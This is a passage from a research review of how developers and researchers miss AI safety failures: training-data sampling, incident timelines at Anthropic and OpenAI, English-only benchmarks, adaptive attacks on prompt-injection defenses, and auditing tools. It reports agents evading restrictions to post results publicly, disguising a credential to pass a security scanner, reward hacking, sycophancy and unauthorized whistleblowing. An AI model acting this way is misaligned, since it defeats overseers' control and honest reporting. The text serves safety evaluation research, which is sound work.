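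Checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly have found the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that such a sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. Even 36 episodes would give a 95% chance. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, makes the same argument in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the error in the earlier models, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check for new environments. Redwood describes these estimates as speculation, since it could not see how Anthropic works.

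A sample of 100 episodes would probably miss rarer faults. A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, most of them near the end of training. A sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of catching a 0.01% fault, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 episodes. Redwood instead suggests an automatic check that changes the reasoning in an episode, leaves everything else alone and tests whether the score changes. A program can do this for very large numbers of episodes.

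The calculation also assumes that the sample covers every kind of task and that the reader knows what to look for. A reviewer who sampled only programming tasks would have found nothing, however many they read. If a reader who was not thinking about hidden reasoning had a 1 in 20 chance of noticing each exposed episode, they would find the 8% fault in a sample of 100 only about a third of the time. Redwood guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault.

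Anthropic had less excuse the second time because it had already discovered the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that it should then have changed its process so that the error could not happen again. In Anthropic's defense, Redwood notes that the company's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. But Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents, published in July, three months after the disclosure, did rely on it. Nobody has shown that the exposure affected Mythos 5, a later model, or that it made the explanation wrong.

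### Failures that developers caught sooner

Anthropic caught one training fault within days. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, repaired the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. People were watching this run for reward hacking, a fault they already knew about, and losing three days of training was a small setback.

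OpenAI caught another set of failures through staged release, which means giving a model to a small group before a larger one. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first opened to limited, monitored use by its own staff. In one case, the model was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up rather than find a way around the restrictions. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

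OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behavior. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that evaluates a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions better kept them within limits for longer. Anthropic's experiment with fading reminders is consistent with these findings.

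Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The account, published on July 20, doesn't date the first incident, so the delay in noticing the problem is unknown, but OpenAI found it before giving the model to customers. Limited access did not contain everything, because outsiders copied the published results before OpenAI withdrew them.

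Similarly, Anthropic reports that the most concerning behavior in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared while employees were using the model for complex work, and that the company's tests had not revealed it. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first gave employees access. It then added training tasks that penalized the behavior, and says these were among its most effective remedies.

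In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against those results. OpenAI later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision and that it would treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch.

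The three-day delay is a poor measure of how well OpenAI's process worked. Testers had sensed the problem before release, and the public recognized it quickly because it affected ordinary conversations. A fault that appears in one in 20,000 long agent runs would not have produced the same complaints.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to look for such faults before release, using tests built from real traffic. It takes anonymized ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has a new model write another. Because the conversations are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and nobody has to think of each failure in advance. For example, the method exposed a fault that few people would have written a test for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

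Tests that replay past traffic cover the conditions users already create, in roughly the same proportions. They are much weaker for testing a new ability, because it has no past traffic. They also work better for chat than for agents, because an agent's environment has to be rebuilt. OpenAI noted that its replays of the long-running model did not always reproduce the original misconduct, partly because the reconstructions were imperfect.

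### What separates the slow cases from the fast ones

| Failure | Who was reading | What they were looking for | What happened to a warning | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking during Anthropic's tests | Automated review of a sample | No search for internet access until July 2026 | No system stopped the runs | 3 weeks to 7 months |
| Reasoning exposed to scoring | Apparently nobody with the task of checking | Other faults in training | No known warning about this error | Probably 2 months or more |
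| Reward hacking in Mythos Preview | Staff monitoring the training | A fault they already knew | Anthropic discarded the training | Days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Its users and monitors inside the company | Unwanted actions in general | OpenAI paused access | Not published, but before wider release |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Expert testers, then the public | General impressions | OpenAI released the model, then withdrew it | Before release by testers |

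Developers seem to miss failures in their own data mainly because nobody is reading it. The best comparison is within OpenAI, which caught its long-running model misbehaving in monitored use but did not stop the attack on Hugging Face in time. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform but does not, by default, monitor the separate system where it evaluates models. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. Anthropic also monitored everyday internal use closely and did little monitoring of tests, although tests were where both companies had removed the most safeguards.

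The comparison is imperfect because the failures differed in how often they occurred and how visible they were, and because the description of OpenAI's monitoring comes from one person. But it is consistent with the speed of Anthropic's July review, which needed no new model and apparently no new data.

Knowing what to look for matters nearly as much, because someone checking for a different problem can read a transcript and miss the failure in it. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation, and its second-stage filter discarded correct warnings about deleted jobs. People are better than filters at noticing things they did not expect, as the sycophancy testers did, but they can read only a tiny share of the data. At the time of the April report, Anthropic's researchers were manually reviewing about 50 of their monitor's cases a week.

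The power to stop a release determines whether noticing a failure changes anything, though it does not help anyone notice one. In the sycophancy case and in the choice between versions of Mythos 5, developers gave more weight to clear evidence that people liked the model than to a vague worry about its behavior. Reviewers also had a reason to dismiss flagged environments, because each flag they accepted meant more work during a rush. Anthropic has since installed a program that blocks an agent's action and ends the test if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, which could cut the delay for that particular failure from months to seconds.

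Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. They chose which incidents to publish, how to rate their severity and which dates to leave out, and a problem found and fixed is more flattering than one still unresolved. Anthropic's change of explanation within six weeks shows how much can depend on the first account. One partial exception is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and employees. It had much less access for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have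 vetoed its publication.

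## Why do researchers test some conditions and neglect others?

Researchers mostly test what earlier researchers tested, because this keeps results comparable and costs less. In safety research, the usual test is a fixed list of single messages in English. Several reviews of published work document this narrow focus well, but there is less evidence about its causes, and it may be partly reasonable.

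### How much of the research is in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They labeled nearly 300 papers by hand for topic and language, and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models. To check the labeling, pairs of annotators independently labeled four sets of 20 papers. Their agreement averaged between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the label, where 1 is perfect.

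| Year | English-only papers | Papers with other languages | Gap | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

The gap grew from 5 papers a year to 83, but mainly because the whole field grew. The English-only share shows no steady rise.

English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, the second most studied language. Other languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that they studied English, while every paper on other languages named them. Readers can easily mistake an unlabeled English result for a result about language models in general, so they have no reason to look for a gap.

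Developers also report little safety work in languages other than English. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models that had technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and red teaming in more than one language. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it. Meta reported red teaming Llama 3 in eight languages, but other developers have since adapted it to more languages, such as Indonesian.

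The survey leaves out machine-learning conferences, preprints and rejected papers. It therefore omits Deng and colleagues' machine-learning conference paper, one of the three studies that measured the language failure in October 2023. The keyword search also misses papers on topics such as toxic language if their abstracts never mention safety. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected the most linguistic diversity there, so the imbalance could be worse elsewhere.

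Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) separately found almost the same share in *SafetyPrompts*, where 78.5% of the 144 open safety datasets they reviewed were only in English. The habit of testing only in English is also older than most safety research. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified 461 talks on every kind of language technology from ACL's 2021 conference and found that 69.4% tested only English.

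### Other conditions that benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges, 89% use fixed data, and 81% test only for risks the designers already knew and had specified. Only two (1%) look for risks nobody had foreseen, and only 34% list the risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues say that their exact counts are indicative, but that labeling errors are unlikely to change the overall picture.

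Tests of agents also have gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, nine of which focus on several agents working together. All nine run in closed test environments with limited tools, and none tests whether a failure spreads from one agent to another in a deployed system. The review also found no systematic testing of compaction, in which an agent on a long task shortens its own history to fit the amount of text it can process. Any agent that runs long enough has to do this, and the shortened history could easily omit a limit that the user set at the start.

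### How an average hides a failure

Even researchers who test ten languages can miss a failure if they average the results. To show this, Yong and colleagues took the scores from *All Languages Matter*, the 2023 study of ten languages, and compared each model's lowest score with its average. A score of 100 means every reply was harmless.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
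|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average, but PaLM 2 does best in the worst case. Four in five of the Bengali replies from Vicuna, an open chatbot, were unsafe, but its average doesn't show this.

Testing more languages makes a failure in any one of them harder to see in the average score. In a test of *n* languages, a drop of *d* points in one language lowers the average by *d*/*n*. If a model's score fell from 90 to 0 in one language, its average would fall by 9 points in a ten-language test and by 1.5 points in a sixty-language test.

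Missing scores can also mislead. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. On the eight languages where both models have scores, Vicuna averages 78.9 and overtakes Llama 2.

The lowest score across languages can mislead. It may reflect an unreliable judge in one language, and adding languages can lower it but never raise it, so a developer who tests sixty languages will tend to look worse than one who tests five. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and suggest that researchers explore a separate safety threshold for each language. Publishing the score for every language would avoid most of these problems, but would make the table longer.

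### How shared benchmarks keep a condition untested

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a new defense beats five earlier ones. If the papers introducing those five all reported results on AdvBench in English, the researcher can run only the new defense and quote the other five scores. If none of them reported results in Swahili, the same comparison in Swahili requires running all six defenses, five of them built by other people. The researcher uses AdvBench in English, and the next researcher has six scores to quote. Swahili can stay untested for years even if everyone involved thinks it is important.

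The published record fits this account. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still tests defenses on the AdvBench requests from 2023, along with three other established sets. Röttger and colleagues found that the share of newly published safety datasets that reused older data rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2024. They see the increase as a sign of a maturing field, but datasets built from older ones also tend to have the same gaps.

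Even attempts to improve the tests reuse existing questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created *GuidedBench* to correct the unreliable scoring they had found in 37 jailbreak studies, but they built its 200 questions from six datasets that other researchers already used. They excluded translated questions because they regard translation as a kind of attack, although they included a multilingual attack among the ten they tested. They also kept only questions that the relevant models refused when asked plainly, and left out open models such as Mixtral, which failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench. These rules make sense for comparing attacks, but they limit the test to models and questions for which safety training already works.

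Developers rely on old tests too. Röttger and colleagues examined the release documents for 29 leading models in July 2024. The five open safety datasets developers used most were all from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets they reviewed came out in 2023 or later. Developers may have tested more conditions privately, since 11 of the 16 releases that reported any safety results used undisclosed data.

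Shared starting points also discourage tests that change two conditions at once. Ruder and colleagues argue that researchers treat measuring accuracy in English as the standard experiment and usually change one aspect of it at a time, partly to keep their results easy to interpret. Of the talks they classified, 6.1% contributed to more than one of four areas (multilingual work, fairness, efficiency and interpretability). Because each area is uncommon, random combination would give only about 7.6%, so this figure is weak evidence. But fewer than 1% of the talks combined any two of multilingual work, fairness and interpretability, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

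If four dimensions have five settings each, changing one dimension at a time covers 17 of the 625 combinations. A failure can be severe in one of the other 608. In Atil and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o usually replied safely to plain requests in Bengali and to adversarial wording in English, but rarely to adversarial wording in Bengali.

### What peer reviewers reward

Reviewers could correct the habit by asking for tests in more languages, but they seem to ask this mostly of papers that already study a language other than English. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 15,645 reviews for comments that judged a paper by its choice of language instead of its merit. The model found such comments in 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.37% of reviews of English papers.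 Most of the comments were negative. Among 73 negative comments that people had identified, Barkhordar and colleagues found that 62% made unjustified demands for evidence from other languages.

The true gap may be smaller. The AI model wrongly flagged 4% of the unbiased comments in a deliberately difficult test, and reviews of non-English papers probably contain more remarks about language that it could misclassify. The study also did not measure whether biased comments changed which papers the conferences accepted.

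Reviewers' demands could help explain why researchers so often study languages other than English in large groups. In the survey by Yong and colleagues, 25% of the papers on a single non-English language appeared at workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences, compared with 17% of the English-only papers. In their May 2025 preprint, they concluded that non-English research faces a higher barrier at prestigious conferences. In the published version, they offer this only as a possible reason. The added caution is right, because the survey included just 49 papers that were not English-only, and only some of those covered a single language.

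Reviewers also prize novelty. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) labeled weak reasons for dismissing a paper in 500 passages from peer reviews. The most common was an unjustified demand for extra experiments, followed by a complaint about insufficient novelty. They cite a report on ACL's 2023 conference in which weak reasons of this general kind made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for ACL conferences, warns reviewers against rejecting work merely because its results are unsurprising or negative, or because its topic is narrow. The warning suggests that the organizers have seen the problem often enough to address it.

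A researcher who runs a known safety test in Hausa could face all three objections. A failure may look unsurprising, a clean result is negative, and the topic is narrow either way. If the researcher therefore doesn't publish a clean result, others can't tell whether the test found no problem in Hausa or nobody ran it. The incentives could plausibly have this effect, but these studies did not count how many safety tests researchers skip or leave unpublished because of them.

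### Cost, access and the pressure to release

When researchers test conversations in other languages, the work of reading replies grows quickly. AdvBench produces 520 replies in English, but it would produce 26,000 in ten languages with five replies per conversation. At one minute per reply, a person could read the English set in about nine hours, while the larger set would take 433 hours and require readers of ten languages.

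Researchers reduce costs by automating the writing and translation of tests. One dataset in the review by Röttger and colleagues covers 106 languages, but its creators translated the English test cases automatically. Language models wrote all the test items in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. Automation makes it much easier to cover a language, but *TukaBench* showed that translated requests miss some failures.

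Access determines which dimensions outsiders can test. Researchers found the fine-tuning failure within weeks of gaining access to OpenAI's service. But 16 of the 29 leading models in the 2024 review were available only through their developers' interfaces, so outsiders could not examine or change the weights. Outsiders also usually can't run experiments inside a company's working system of agents, which may be why the multi-agent benchmarks all use closed environments. Legal risk may deter some outsiders who could get around these limits.

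Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to release a model before testing neglected conditions. In the same review, developers reported no safety results for 13 of the 29 releases, including GPT-4o, which Röttger and colleagues considered the strongest model at the time. This does not show that haste was the reason. The claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic's account of producing training environments faster than it could vet them is better evidence of haste, because the company was admitting its own fault.

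### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can also appear to make progress on safety by reporting tests on which more capable models automatically do better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how many safety benchmarks behave this way. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score:

> capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

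Each *z* is the model's result on one of 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics or medical knowledge, rescaled so that the tests are comparable. Ren and colleagues chose the weights *w* so that the score captures as much of the variation between models as one number can, about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

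| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives replies that people would prefer | 79% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | The model resists them | −31% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not simply repeat the user's view | −67% |
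| WMDP, biology section | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. One was TruthfulQA, the open safety dataset that developers reported most often, in 8 of the 16 releases with any safety results. A company could therefore publish a rising "safety" score without improving anything specific to safety.

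This does not explain why researchers neglect languages in jailbreak tests, since scores on those tests did not track capability. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be narrow. For example, an English-only jailbreak test may miss a failure in Bengali. A high correlation does not make a test worthless, because some properties that improve with capability also matter for safety. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

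They also suggest that companies report such scores for public relations, and that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. Both incentives are plausible. They give an example of a company reporting a benchmark that mostly measures capability, but they give no data on how often funding changes what researchers study.

### Whether the concentration is reasonable

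Researchers can't test every condition, and English and single messages may account for most use and most harm. If so, the usual tests cover the conditions that matter most, and spreading the same effort over a hundred conditions would leave each one poorly tested.

Yu and colleagues propose a formula that helps to assess this argument:

> calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

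It estimates how often a model answers a given kind of harmful request in ordinary use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 84.8% in a sexual content category. But requests about sexual content were over a hundred times as common in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The formula gives about 1 answered request per 100,000 for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a figure equivalent to 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from their inputs.)

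The same reasoning works for languages. Let *e* be the share of harmful requests that people write in English. If ChatGPT's rates of unsafe replies in *All Languages Matter* (1.0% in English and 15.9% elsewhere) held in real use, the other languages would produce more unsafe replies in total whenever

> 15.9% × (1 − *e*) > 1.0% × *e*

which is true if *e* is below 94%. Concentrating on English was therefore hard to justify for the ChatGPT of 2023, unless nearly all harmful requests were in English. The argument is stronger for GPT-4o, whose language gap had largely closed for plain requests.

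Counting chats understates how much of a chatbot's use happens in long conversations. If 1% of chats have 50 or more messages, as on Bing in 2023, and the rest average five, the long chats contain at least 9% of all messages. Severity also matters, because a bad reply to someone in a mental health crisis can do far more harm than most bad replies.

Yu and colleagues tried to include severity in an example about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental health advice. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%. But they estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on several such assumptions and does not count actual injuries, but it shows how the calculation could work with better data.

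Giving more weight to the conditions people use most makes sense for harms that users do not seek, but much less sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can translate the request or keep talking until the model complies, so the condition where safeguards are weakest matters even if few people normally use it. Most jailbreak benchmarks contain harmful requests of this kind, so the argument for weighting by ordinary use is weakest there.

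Developers hold most of the data needed to answer the question for accidental harm. They would need to publish the share of risky requests by language, conversation length and tool use, the rate of unsafe replies in each condition, and what they know about the harm that followed. Public collections such as WildChat can replace some of this data, but their users may differ from a company's customers.

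Testing the effect of peer review would require different data. ACL conferences already let authors state which languages they studied but keep the answers private, and Yong and colleagues recommend making them public. If the conferences also released the answers for rejected papers, researchers could compare acceptance rates for English-only papers and other papers of similar quality. Equal rates would suggest that the imbalance arises earlier, when researchers choose what to study.

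## Which tests before release find failures sooner?

Adaptive testing, in which the tester knows the defense and designs the test against it, has the strongest record. In October 2025, one team used it to defeat all twelve published defenses it tried, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. Three other practices are promising but less proven: testing a model in conditions its safety training left out, searching automatically for odd behavior, and forecasting rare failures from small samples. Nobody seems to have tried all four on the same model and measured how many months sooner each one found failures, so the case for each depends on what it has found and how early someone could have run it.

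### Tests designed against the defense

Adaptive testing, in which researchers design a test around each defense, comes from image recognition. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a program mislabel it, and researchers have published many defenses against this. The standard test of a defense changes the picture in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the program's error fastest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so the standard test could no longer find mistakes that the program could still make. Adaptive tests cut the program's accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defenses, and to 55% for the other. The paper came out in February 2018,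 before the conference met.

They also listed five warning signs of this flaw, such as a random search finding mistakes that the gradient search missed, and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. The list was meant to help researchers adapt their tests. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers began to use it as a fixed test and to treat the result as sufficient proof that a defense did or did not have the flaw, although a defense can have the flaw without showing the signs.

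Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defenses tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they defeated all thirteen defenses they selected from three leading conferences, even though almost all of the original papers included an adaptive test. Researchers had often reused a test adapted to an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own, although the tools for a better test already existed. No single approach would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

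Researchers who moved on to language models mostly dropped the habit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that most developers of defenses had used a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or a general-purpose search program with little computing power and no changes to suit the defense. A fixed list shows only whether a defense blocks inputs that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, tested twelve defenses adaptively. Success rates were above 90% for most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows five whose publication dates are clear:

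| Defense | How it works | Published | Months until the adaptive test | Success rate of the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of hostile instructions | February 2024 | 20 | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | March 2024 | 19 | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | October 2024 | 12 | over 95% |
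| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | May 2025 | 5 | over 90% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of hostile instructions | July 2025 | 3 | 96% |

On a fixed list of tests, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

The delays in the table are upper limits, because someone else may have found a weakness first. For example, Li and colleagues published a weakness in Circuit Breakers, another of the twelve defenses, in their August 2024 retest, where it is labeled RR. That was 14 months before Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a 100% success rate. Nasr and colleagues used known methods with more care and computing power, so the original developers could probably have found many of these failures before publication.

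The twelve defenses provide less evidence about safety training than their number suggests, because ten were meant to stop prompt injection and only two (Circuit Breakers and a specially optimized standing instruction) were meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also used a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail at all. A rate of 96% under those conditions does not predict how often the defense would fail with ordinary users.

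People were still better than programs at breaking defenses. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated every defense they faced. On a subset of the scenarios, the fixed tests never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The last figure is the combined result of hundreds of people and doesn't measure how good any one of them is. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defense to spend some time trying to break it by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

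Some defenses hold up under adaptive tests, though a pass may only mean that the tester was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) retested a defense that works outside the model by restricting the actions an agent can take. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the test was adapted to the defense and 2.6% afterward. The sample was tiny (n = 3, apparently three runs), and the paper leaves stronger models and stronger attacks to future work. But a rule that blocks an action regardless of what the model has read gives a tester less to exploit than the model's own judgement does.

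Researchers may be returning to the habit of testing defenses adaptively, with a tester who knows the defense. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies several defenses used together, and every number in it comes from such a tester. It labels the one defense that was too expensive to test this way. Such a label is easy to add and helps readers see which results they should trust less.

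### Leaving a whole condition out of the training

An adaptive test shows whether a determined person can get around a defense, but it does not directly show whether safety training carries over to conditions it didn't cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes held-out tests, which measure generalization within a range the tester has declared, from adaptive retesting, which measures whether a defense has changed where a system is vulnerable.

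A developer can hold out a whole condition by removing every safety example of one kind, such as those that involve tools, training the model on the rest, and then testing it with tools. The developer repeats this for other conditions and reports the worst result. This estimates how well the training method copes with a condition that nobody thought to include. The developer can still train the released model on all of the examples.

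The more common method is to set aside a random tenth of the examples for testing. This can't show whether a safety technique generalizes to tool use, because examples with tools would appear in both the training and test sets.

Dai and colleagues trained defenses for agents in one tool domain and tested them in eight others. Testing only in the first domain could not have shown which defense would carry over.

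The method has two practical drawbacks. Each held-out condition requires its own training run, which is expensive for a large model, and results from a smaller version may not apply to it. A condition also stops being held out once the developer trains on the failures found there, so someone has to keep finding new conditions.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. Suppose a developer lists six dimensions with four values each, such as four languages, four lengths of conversation and four sets of tools. The number of possible conditions is

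> 4⁶ = 4,096

The usual shortcut is to change one dimension at a time from a standard condition, such as a single English message without tools, and this requires testing 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 conditions.

Pairwise testing is a better shortcut. It tests every value of each dimension at least once with every value of every other dimension. With six dimensions of four values each, any two dimensions have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. Each condition covers only one of those 16 pairs, so at least 16 conditions are needed. A standard design covers all the pairs, across all six dimensions, in 25 conditions.

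| Plan | Conditions | Pairs of values covered | Requests, at 100 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one dimension at a time | 19 | 105 of 240 | 1,900 |
| Cover every pair | 25 | 240 of 240 | 2,500 |
| Cover every combination of three | 64 | 240 of 240 | 6,400 |
| Test everything | 4,096 | 240 of 240 | 409,600 |

The usual shortcut misses 135 pairs, all of which differ from the standard condition in both dimensions. A test set with six more conditions than the shortcut can cover them. GPT-4o's failure on adversarial wording in Bengali was of this type.

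Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS 20B. One change to the form of a request produced harmful answers in one of seven harm categories, and pairs of changes did so in two to five. All three changes together produced harmful answers in no more categories than the most effective pair. The study used only 70 requests. It also reports results for just one of the three changes on its own, so some of the increase may come from the second change alone rather than from the combination.

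A pairwise plan can miss a failure even when it includes the pair of settings that causes it. Most pairs appear in only one or two of the 25 conditions, alongside four other settings. If one of those settings is a language that the model barely understands, the pair may look safe only because the model can't follow the request. Testing harmless requests in the same conditions would reveal this. Rare failures can also be missed. If 100 harmful requests in a condition produce no failures, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate there is below about 3%. Pairwise testing is therefore good at finding common failures in neglected conditions, the kind that went unnoticed for months in several languages.

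### Programs that look for odd behavior

Pairwise testing needs a list of conditions, but an automated search can test situations that nobody listed, because a language model invents many of the details of the test.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario or behavior to investigate. An "auditor" model plans a conversation with the model under test, plays the user, and makes up tools and their results. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic says testing a new idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

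In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. In some scenarios, a model working as an agent for a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders without permission, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A fixed list of harmful requests would not have revealed this behavior, because nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful.

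Petri's scores are much less useful than its transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which raised the number of scenarios to 181, warns that the scores mean little except for comparing models, because they depend on how many scenarios could provoke a given behavior. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) adds that the auditor's ability limits what it can find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which experimented with giving auditors transcripts to work from, reports that the result can also depend on what the auditor knows. A low score may therefore reflect a weak or poorly informed auditor.

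*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for measuring a behavior that someone has already identified. A model studies a description of the behavior, writes scenarios that might provoke it, and acts out each scenario with the model under test. A judge then scores the behavior from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviors for 16 models in a few days.

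The test of Bloom used models with hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores. However, the results depended heavily on which model acted out the scenarios. For one odd behavior, most of these models produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered and original models, while GPT-5 produced a gap of 1. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behavior was nearly absent.

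### How SURF finds a trigger

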